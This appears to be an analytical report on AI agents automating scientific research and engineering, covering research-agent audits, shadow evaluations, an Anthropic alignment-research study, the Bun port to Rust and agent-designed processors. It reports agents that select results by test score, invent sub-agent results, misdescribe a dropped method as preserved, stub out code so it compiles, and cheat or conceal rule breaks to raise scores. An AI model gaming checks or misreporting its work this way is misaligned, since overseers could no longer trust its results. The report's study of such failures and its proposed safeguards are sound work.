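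The developers did not dispute the main findings. Samuel Schmidgall of Johns Hopkins University, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the findings were "worth taking seriously". In his view, current systems already carry plenty of disclaimers that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, said that his team does not advocate publishing such systems' outputs "as is", according to NDTV.

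These replies are reasonable, but accepting them removes much of the appeal of a system that completes a study on its own. Users also wouldn't learn from a disclaimer that they should check the logs as well as the finished paper.

The audit is also limited because it covered only two systems and one field, and the models are now old. For The AI Scientist, Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Anthropic had withdrawn the original model, whereas Yamada and colleagues used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. A better model might stick to the dataset it was given, but it would not by itself fix the selection problem, which comes from showing test scores to the selector.

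### Science One and its evidence chains

Two later systems try to build the checks into the research process. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a Google prototype of the same name from July 2026, which requires every claim in a paper to link to recorded evidence that supports it. References can come only from a database search, never from the model's memory. The system saves the raw scores in a record that the agents can read but not change. As it writes, it tags each factual claim with the file that supports it, and a separate verifier compares the two. If a claim goes further than its evidence, the system rewrites it more cautiously.

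Google also audited 75 papers by Science One and rival systems, including The AI Scientist, on five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. The audit made four checks:

- whether rerunning the code gives the reported score
- whether the code solves the task rather than exploiting the scoring program or reading the answers
- whether each reference exists
- whether the code does what the method section describes

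The worst rival system invented 21% of its references. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms, such as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver", when the code was a simple rule of thumb. Science One had no invented references, all its scores were reproducible, and its code matched its descriptions more closely than any rival's did. It also equalled or beat human experts on all five problems, so the checks don't seem to have hurt its performance.

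Google designed the audit around the same principle as its own system, so Science One's first place is unsurprising. The sample is also small. If Google divided the papers evenly among the five systems, each wrote 15, and a system whose 15 scores were all reproducible could still have a failure rate as high as 18%. The result for references is the most convincing, since looking a paper up in a database takes little judgement. Deciding whether code matches its description takes more, and Google used language models to do it.

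More importantly, these checks would not catch selective reporting. Variant B's 71.8% in the example above would pass, because it is in the log and a rerun on the same test set would reproduce it. Science One also tries many solutions in parallel and refines those that score highest. Selecting by score is fine if the goal is the best schedule for a fixed set of transactions, because the score measures what the user wants, but it is a problem if the paper claims that the method will work as well on new data.

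### OmniScientist's checks in code

OmniScientist, an August 2026 system from the National University of Singapore and Oxford, does address selection. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) ran it on 36 public datasets, from earthquake recordings to chest X-rays. Three agents work in turn on the idea, the experiments and the paper. An agent can't declare the idea or the experiments finished until a program has checked its work. If the work fails, the agent is told why and tries again.

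At the idea stage, for example, the program requires at least three literature searches and rejects claims such as "first" or "no prior work". After the experiments, it checks that the agent ran code on the real data and that every reported number appears in the code's output. The main finding must be statistically significant unless the agent reports a null or inconclusive result. The agent must also correct for the number of tests it ran, including those it leaves out of the paper. With the simplest correction, an agent that ran ten tests needs a p-value below 0.005, whereas counting only six of them would raise the threshold to 0.008.

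The checks rejected work 115 times, and only 4 of the 36 runs got through without a rejection.

| Reason for rejection | Idea stage | Experiment stage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-significant analysis kept as a finding | – | 51 |
| Main finding missing or wrongly chosen | – | 9 |
| Required information left blank | 25 | 24 |
| Anything else | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 87 |

The selection of results was by far the largest problem, accounting for 60 of the 115 rejections across both stages, or just over half. Li and colleagues write that it accounted for two-thirds of all rejections, but that is true only of the experiment stage, where the share was 60 of 87. In 26 of the 36 runs, the agent tried to keep a non-significant analysis in the paper as a finding. The agents rarely invented numbers, and only one rejection in the whole study was for a number that didn't appear in the output.

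OmniScientist's solution is questionable, however, because it removes non-significant analyses from the paper and keeps them only in the execution log. It did this with 67 of 332 analyses, about a fifth. The correction for multiple tests makes a chance finding less likely to pass, but someone who reads only the paper still sees mostly significant results. If a treatment helped in one analysis and made no difference in two others, a doctor would want to know about all three. Listing the removed analyses in an appendix would be an easy improvement.

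The count of tests may also be incomplete. The program checks that the agent's stated count covers the analyses it removed, but an agent could try an analysis in an early script, drop it and never list it. An average run executed code about 32 times and listed only nine analyses. Many of those executions were probably bug fixes rather than new tests, but someone would have to read the scripts to find out.

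The system can report a failed hypothesis. In a study of earthquake recordings, it found that 163 of 750 recordings labelled as noise contained bursts of coherent ground motion. It had also predicted a pattern across instrument types, but the data contradicted it, and the system reported the overall result as mixed. Of the 36 runs, 17 ended in a mixed verdict and two in a refuted hypothesis, so the checks don't force every study to succeed.

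OmniScientist produced a full manuscript from one run that never passed the experiment check. A laboratory using such a system would need to make sure that a failed check stops the work. Li and colleagues also evaluated their own system, and two language models rather than human experts scored the papers. The team's figures count the errors that the checks caught, so someone outside the team would have to go through the finished papers and their logs to find out how many the checks missed.

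## Agents given open research questions

The strongest evidence for The AI Scientist was one paper that reviewers rated good enough for a workshop. Peer review is a weak test of an agent's research, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts.

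A laboratory that wants to hand over a whole project needs to know whether the answer would satisfy someone who knows the question well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to review the results.

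### Two unpublished questions

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as clinical or financial records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but stays silent when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

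Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Each had $3,000 of model use, extra money for graphics processors, a computer with web access, and five days, which the team later extended to six. They could get reviews from a sub-agent that saw only the finished PDF, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but left the research decisions to the agents.

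The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

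The authors still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

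David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that the agent in the personas paper had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of these traits, then measured the traits mainly by counting those words, so a model that had picked up only the vocabulary would have scored well. Africa did find it interesting that training a model on the style of a misbehaving model, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more widely.

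### Abandoning hypotheses too early

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents did worse once experiments failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and never changed direction again. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, dropped it after a small test, and ended up with one of its least interesting hypotheses.

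A negative result from a small test is a poor reason to drop an idea. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that runs it once will discard a good idea 70% of the time. Three independent attempts would reduce that to 34%. Both agents could have run more tests, since each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' reviewing sub-agent never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. This record does not show how good the sub-agent's judgement was, because it saw only bad papers and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. A laboratory could test the sub-agent's judgement by including some good papers.

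Judging by the logs, a useful time for a human check is when an agent is about to abandon its main hypothesis. A researcher who looked at the TabPFN project after 14 hours could have asked for a larger test on real data while there was still time to run it.

### What two case studies can establish

To see whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the first by finding and using a dataset with a real shift of this kind, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. The team judged that the paper's experiments were again too small and that the paper contributed nothing new. They report no score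 from the original authors for this paper, so the rerun is weaker evidence than the first two.

Two rejections are too few to establish a failure rate, because an agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the count. They show that both papers fell far short and that similar mistakes appeared in all three runs.

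The test may have been harsh. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The original authors had spent much longer and used far more computing power, and no human team attempted the questions in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs and output.

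I would be wrong to treat the result as permanent, too.

Claude Opus 4.8 already has successors, and the team plans to test some of them. The study supports only the claim that, in mid-2026, a laboratory could not give a capable agent a question like these and expect a publishable answer.

### Four attempts and six kinds of failure

An earlier experiment with weaker models had a similar outcome. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to go from an idea to a machine-learning paper. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Only one attempt produced a finished paper, and the other three failed during the experiments or when an agent evaluated them.

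Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Reinstalling an outdated library despite instructions to use another |
| Implementation drift | Replacing a difficult method with an easier one |
| Losing track of earlier work | Making up new settings instead of using those in the plan |
| Overexcitement | Calling a modest result the "first ever" in its field |
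| Too little knowledge of the field | Continuing when the baseline performed 95% below its published level |
| Poor scientific taste | Testing a hypothesis with a single random seed |

Implementation drift is the hardest of these to spot in a finished paper because the simplified code still runs and produces results. One of the failed attempts shows how it happens.

The agents proposed combining tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, with a model that predicts several outcomes for each move. A planner that expects only one outcome from each move may send a robot across slippery ice too close to a pit, because it doesn't account for the robot sometimes sliding sideways. The search and the model would be trained together, so that the model became most accurate about the outcomes that matter for decisions. Two outside experts liked the idea but warned that it would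 be hard to implement.

The project then went wrong in four steps:

1. Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but the training program sent it many at once.
2. Making the two fit multiplied the computation, and the program completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour.
3. The run hit the cloud service's time limit. Claude Code treated the slow training as a fault in the method and did not look for a way around the limit.
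4. It replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

The change removed tree search, which the project existed to test, yet Claude Code described it as preserving the project's "core 'joint optimization' idea". An evaluation agent noticed that the method's name no longer matched the code. It also found that the test was too easy to show anything, since the new method and the baseline both avoided nearly every hazard.

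A research plan can name the component that the project is meant to test and require the agent to stop before removing it. A program can check that the code still calls the tree search, but a person should decide whether a simpler version is still worth testing.

People had chosen the attempt that succeeded because it was easier to carry out. The original idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, by asking the same thing several times and measuring how much the answers varied. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and an agent then changed the project into a study of why. Well-trained models often refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector classified prompts with consistent answers as safe.

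Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 submissions. Two of its three AI reviewers and its human reviewer rated it a borderline accept, and the third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept. Like the TabPFN paper, this one reported a negative result, but it explained why the method failed and limited its conclusion to the version tested. People had helped by spotting faulty output and toning down the claims.

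### When a program can score the answer

Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the shadow evaluations, did very well in an Anthropic study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

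For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks that measure the behaviour. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

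(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. An agent could not succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

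The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

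Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Scoring by geometric mean added to that disadvantage, since an idea that improved three benchmarks but not the fourth scored zero and its author couldn't fix it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging general abilities. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it somewhat, as choosing variants by test score does.

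Agents in this study did not have to judge when they had answered the question. They could quickly see from the score whether an idea worked, and a bad idea used up about half an hour of training. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what evidence would be convincing and whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed human researchers, and a program scored the results in that study too.

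People did much of the difficult thinking before the agents started, by choosing which behaviours mattered and which benchmarks represented them. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A laboratory could also turn part of the TabPFN question into a benchmark by collecting harmful and harmless data changes and scoring alarms on them. The scores would show which alarm worked best, but not whether the idea was original.

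Agents working toward a score may also cheat to raise it. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed that they had broken a rule. The benchmarks are also imperfect measures, and Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper's title includes "well-characterized", which describes the result better than the broader title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

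### Letting agents choose the question

Agents may be more useful for proposing questions than for judging them. In a 2024 study, experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. When a 2025 follow-up had the ideas carried out, the models' advantage disappeared. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) cites both results and tests what newer agents do when they have to answer a question they chose themselves.

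The research agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its instructions suggested only a broad area: societal problems it could study with public data. It had to list recent technologies, look for problems they could help with, and write at least a dozen questions. It then discarded any that lacked reliable data or whose answers followed from the definitions. A second model criticised the best five questions, and a third reran the finished study and reviewed the draft.

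All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from people. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, on subjects from health to cultural heritage, but their final choices were very similar. Four of the five studies used the same recent kind of satellite data, which was public and well documented.

A person still chose the broad area, and that choice had a large effect. During development, the instructions were changed to remove computer science as the field and add one sentence about societal problems. After this change, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems instead of computer systems. In an earlier run, almost half of the candidates were about storage, caching and similar constraints, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage.

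AI reviewers from two other companies rated the papers' correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but their novelty at 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human experts have published ratings yet, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a specialist would find the questions worthwhile.

The runs suggest that newer agents can finish studies reliably when they choose their own questions. This task is easier than the shadow evaluations because an agent can avoid questions it can't answer, and Fujimura acknowledges that the agents chose partly for feasibility. A company may get less value from a finished answer to a convenient question than from a failed attempt at an important one.

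Experts also know things about a question that aren't in any paper. Trehan and Chopra wrote to the researchers whose papers their agents' ideas drew on. One replied that a proposed method was among the first things they had tried, and that in their experience it could miss details needed to control a robot. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals in the TabPFN paper don't work. An agent that searches the literature will rarely find such failures, because researchers seldom publish them.

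### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Unpublished successes cause a different problem. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to 20. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

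Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. They had not published it, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

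Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed to the result. The article also notes that Anthropic had acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed only the pattern beside it as new.

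Both sides could be right about the facts. The pattern may have been new to the published literature, and Claude may have found it independently, even though Mestre's team had found it first. Human scientists also make the same discovery independently. A literature search can't show who was first when the earlier work is unpublished. Before a company announces a discovery, someone who knows the field can ask the groups working on these enzymes, although a competitor may not want to answer.

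Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Scripps News reports that outside scientists thought the finding deserved further study but was early and incremental. Even so, shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

The execution logs could help show how the agents noticed the pattern, including whether the prompts steered them towards it. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts. The logs could not show whether Mestre's conversations had influenced the model during training. Checking that would require records of the training data, which only Anthropic holds.

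## Design work with automatic tests: a software port and a processor

In Anthropic's study of training methods, agents did well because a program could score every attempt. Programs can also score much design work. Software has test suites, and chip designers simulate a processor long before a factory makes it.

### Bun and its test suite

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs packages and bundles code. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. A program that frees a block of memory too early, or twice, can crash or corrupt data, and one that fails to free memory can use more and more of it. Bun had many such bugs. Rust, another language, frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that could cause them.

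*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He ran about 50 agent workflows on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, and says the team would never have spent that much time on it. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check much of what he reports.

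The job suited agents unusually well because success was already defined as matching what the old program did. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite has about 60,600 tests, which make 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted for the port.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed to keep each data structure in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

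Each piece of work went through the same loop. One agent wrote the code, two or more others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning. In one case, the new code compiled without errors, but the reviewers noticed that it passed a block of memory to another library and freed it before the library used it.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. They translated every file before trying to run anything, then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked on the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

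When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code ran commands that discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later he told them to get every component to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs. The stubs compiled but did nothing, which the compiler alone would not have caught.

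Before merging the port into Bun's main code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried out commands himself, and compared much of the Zig and Rust side by side. He could not have read all million new lines, which would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year, at 500 lines an hour. But the agents had translated the code almost line by line, so anyone who knew the old code could quickly judge a sample of the new.

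Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. By mid-May he was confident enough to merge but not to release. A mistake in merging would have done little harm, because most users still had the Zig version.

### Faults that the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version but had broken in the port. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

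One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true is false. In Bun's Zig code, one assertion also added a file to the development server's list for live updates. Rust omits this type of assertion from the version that users receive, so the server stopped adding the file, and live updates failed in some projects. The version that developers use for debugging still worked.

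Another bug came from a placeholder. The Zig version could store 8.4 million long file names. The port used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. This lowered the limit to 270,272 names, and some real projects exceeded it. They then triggered an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of its memory at that point, possibly without any visible sign, while the Rust version stopped with an error. A search for comments about unfinished work could have found the placeholder before any user did.

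These faults appeared only with a very large project, a particular type of build or an unusual input, such as text with an odd number of bytes in an encoding that uses two bytes per character. A test suite covers the situations its authors thought of, so even 1.39 million checks can miss one that matters to a particular user.

Tests can also fail when nothing is wrong. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that it returned an error. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Somebody had to decide whether Bun should still return an error.

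After the merge, the team added fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review. About 4% of the Rust code remains in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't enforce all its memory rules. Most of these blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C or C++ library.

### What happened after the release

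The first large user was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which switched to the Rust version on 17 June. The developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased version of Bun inside. This confirms the switch, but not Sumner's claim that hardly anyone noticed.

Prisma, a database company, provides more useful outside evidence. Its cloud service pauses idle programs and wakes them when a request arrives. After a program woke, the old version of Bun treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error message. Prisma tested the Rust version against this fault and a memory leak, found that it handled both, and used it for a public beta. Prisma was testing for known faults, so its results can't show how many new ones the port introduced.

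Everyone else received the port in *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August. Fifteen days later, the release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least eight fixes for regressions in version 1.4.0. For example, Bun cancelled web requests too early if their time limit was four seconds or less, and a download could be cut short if the server closed the connection during an upload. The developers don't say whether the port caused these faults, and version 1.4 also added major features, including image processing and browser automation, so the 19 known regressions are only a lower limit on the port's errors.

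Ordinary updates break things too. Version 1.4.1 introduced two regressions, which Bun fixed in version 1.4.2. One regression could make Bun give two variables in a user's program the same name. Some affected programs failed to load, but others ran and computed wrong values. A silent error in a development tool can therefore spread into products that other companies build with it.

No comparable count exists for a port of this size done by hand, so nobody can tell whether a human team would have introduced more or fewer than 19. Still, the port seems to have been worthwhile. By Sumner's count, version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Memory use after 2,000 builds in one process fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, partly thanks to later work on leaks. When a regression reached users, the team could send them a corrected file within weeks.

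### A processor from 219 words

Chip designers also write their designs as code, so an agent can work on a processor in much the same way. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent system that their company, Verkor, built for this purpose. In 12 hours, the system designed VerCore, a small processor that runs the basic instructions of the open RISC-V standard, plus multiplication.

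People supplied a 219-word specification, manuals and software tools. The specification required a five-stage pipeline, in which up to five instructions are in progress at once, each at a different stage, and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The targets were a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The team reports no human input during the run, which the team ended after a certain amount of model use.

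The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it with a sub-agent, and built and tested the parts one by one. It checked the whole design against Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. The agent ran the same test programs on Spike and on a simulation of its own design, then compared the values each wrote to memory and to registers, the processor's small internal stores.

In one test, the comparison with Spike showed that the third write had gone to register 5 instead of register 2. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. By the time a pipelined processor carries out a jump, it has already fetched the next instruction in line, which it must discard. This design didn't discard it, so the processor ran an instruction that the program should have skipped. The agent was able to find and fix the error without help.

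A separate check covers the processor's speed. Electrical signals take time to pass through the circuits, and the slowest path has to finish within one clock cycle. At the target speed of 1.6 GHz, a cycle lasts 625 picoseconds. The slowest path in the finished design needed 676, which limited the processor to 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. At one point the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path. That treats a circuit, whose parts all work at the same time, like software that runs line by line. The timing reports revealed the mistake, but it delayed the work.

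Neither check can supply a missing requirement. When the team left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower design. Comparing results with Spike would not reveal this, because a slow processor can still compute everything correctly. Krishna and colleagues therefore want specifications to be precise and measurable, and expect experienced architects to keep guiding such systems. The comparison also covers only the programs that the agent runs on Spike. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the tests described in the paper use small programs such as CoreMark.

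The VerCore project ended with a layout file, the detailed drawing a factory works from, and nobody manufactured the processor. The design followed ASAP7, a set of rules for a hypothetical manufacturing process that universities use in research, so a company would have to redo the layout for a real factory.

One objection is that the models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) mentions this criticism and reports a harder project. A newer version of the system spent about 80 hours designing a chip for TurboQuant, a method of compressing a language model's working memory. A ready-made design for this would be much harder to find.

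*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) did test its processors on hardware, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure by loading a file. Agents wrote and tested the designs, while a person set the goals at each stage, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop. The worker agents' recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and only 4 runs on the board. Simulating first is sensible because it can rule out a bad design before that design takes up time on the board. Testing on an FPGA also reveals some faults that simulation misses, while the design is still easy to change.

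### Ordering the chip

Until a company orders a chip, a fault in the design exists only in a file. After the order, the factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the circuit, and spends months making chips that all contain the fault. Krishna and colleagues write that one such order can cost up to tens of millions of dollars, and that checking often takes more than half of a chip project's budget.

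In 1994, for example, users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table inside it lacked a few entries. Almost any test program would still have run correctly. Intel could not send its customers a corrected file, so it offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. Engineers can sometimes work around a hardware fault in software, but this may make the chip slower.

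A person should examine the design before the team places the order. Suppose the order costs $20 million, and a design that passes every automatic test still has a 10% chance of containing a fatal fault. A review that catches half of these faults saves $1 million on average (0.10 × 0.5 × $20 million), not counting the months of delay it could prevent, so it would be worth doing even if it cost several hundred thousand dollars. For a software update that the team can withdraw the next day, the same review might cost more than it saves.

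A program can repeat the simulations, so the reviewer should use this time to check which requirements have no test, which programs the agent never ran, and whether the agent changed any test after the design failed it. A named person then has to approve the spending, as at a gate in Stage-Gate.

### A bracket that passes its simulation

Processor designs can be checked against an official standard, but most mechanical parts don't have one. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark that covers nine fields, from structures and robotics to analogue circuits. It runs a model's designs in engineering simulators. This is a much better test than a textbook question, because a beam that breaks in simulation fails however convincing the written explanation is. But a simulator tests a design only with the loads, dimensions and materials that someone has entered.

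Take the e-bike battery from the start of this report. An agent has to design an aluminium bracket that carries the 4 kg battery, which pulls down with a force of about 40 newtons. The bracket is a flat strip fixed to the frame at one end. The stress where it meets the frame is

6*FL* / (*bh*²)

where *F* is the force, *L* the distance from the frame to the battery, *b* the width of the strip and *h* its thickness. With *L* at 50 mm and *b* at 20 mm, the agent looks for the thinnest strip that keeps the stress below half of what the alloy can bear, which is about 275 megapascals (MPa). It chooses 2.1 mm. The stress is 136 MPa, and the design passes.

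| Situation | Stress | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 136 MPa | 275 MPa | Holds |
| Factory makes the strip 1.9 mm thick | 166 MPa | 275 MPa | Holds, with less margin |
| Pothole multiplies the load by five | 680 MPa | 275 MPa | Bends |
| Supplier delivers the alloy without heat treatment | 136 MPa | about 55 MPa | Bends |

The simulation was correct in every case, but only for a bicycle that never moves and a part of exactly the right thickness and material. Small deviations can also combine. At twice the load, a 2.1 mm strip would just hold, at 272 MPa, but a 1.9 mm strip would bend, at 332 MPa. Repeated bumps can crack metal at stresses well below the limit for a single load, so even a simulation of the worst pothole would miss this common kind of failure.

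An engineer in a hurry might have used a 4 mm strip, which is heavier than a stationary bicycle needs. That strip would also have survived the pothole, at a stress of 188 MPa, even though potholes were not in the requirements. An agent that optimises a part removes this accidental margin, so an omitted requirement can do more damage when the agent is better at meeting the written ones.

Someone who knows how customers treat bicycles should therefore approve the loads, tolerances and materials before the agent starts optimising. A program can then test every combination. Before the company pays for production tooling, someone should also shake a real bracket until it breaks.

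### Applying the proposed safeguards

Göpfert and colleagues propose safeguards for automated product development. They describe their work as theoretical and ask for evidence, and these examples provide a little.

Their most useful rule is to separate the people or systems that set a task, carry it out and check the result. An agent that controls the requirements or the tests can make an invalid design pass by changing them. The Bun port mostly followed this rule, since the final tests came from the old program and the reviewing agents didn't write code. The empty stubs suggest what can happen when the check is too weak. But the separation was incomplete, because the writing and reviewing agents used the same model and might have shared its blind spots.

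VerCore's agent wrote its own tests and measured its own cycles per instruction, which breaks the rule as Göpfert and colleagues state it. Banning this would be a mistake, since those tests found real faults. Keeping the final acceptance test out of the agent's control would be enough. For VerCore, an engineer would use both Spike and the design to run a set of programs that the agent had not seen.

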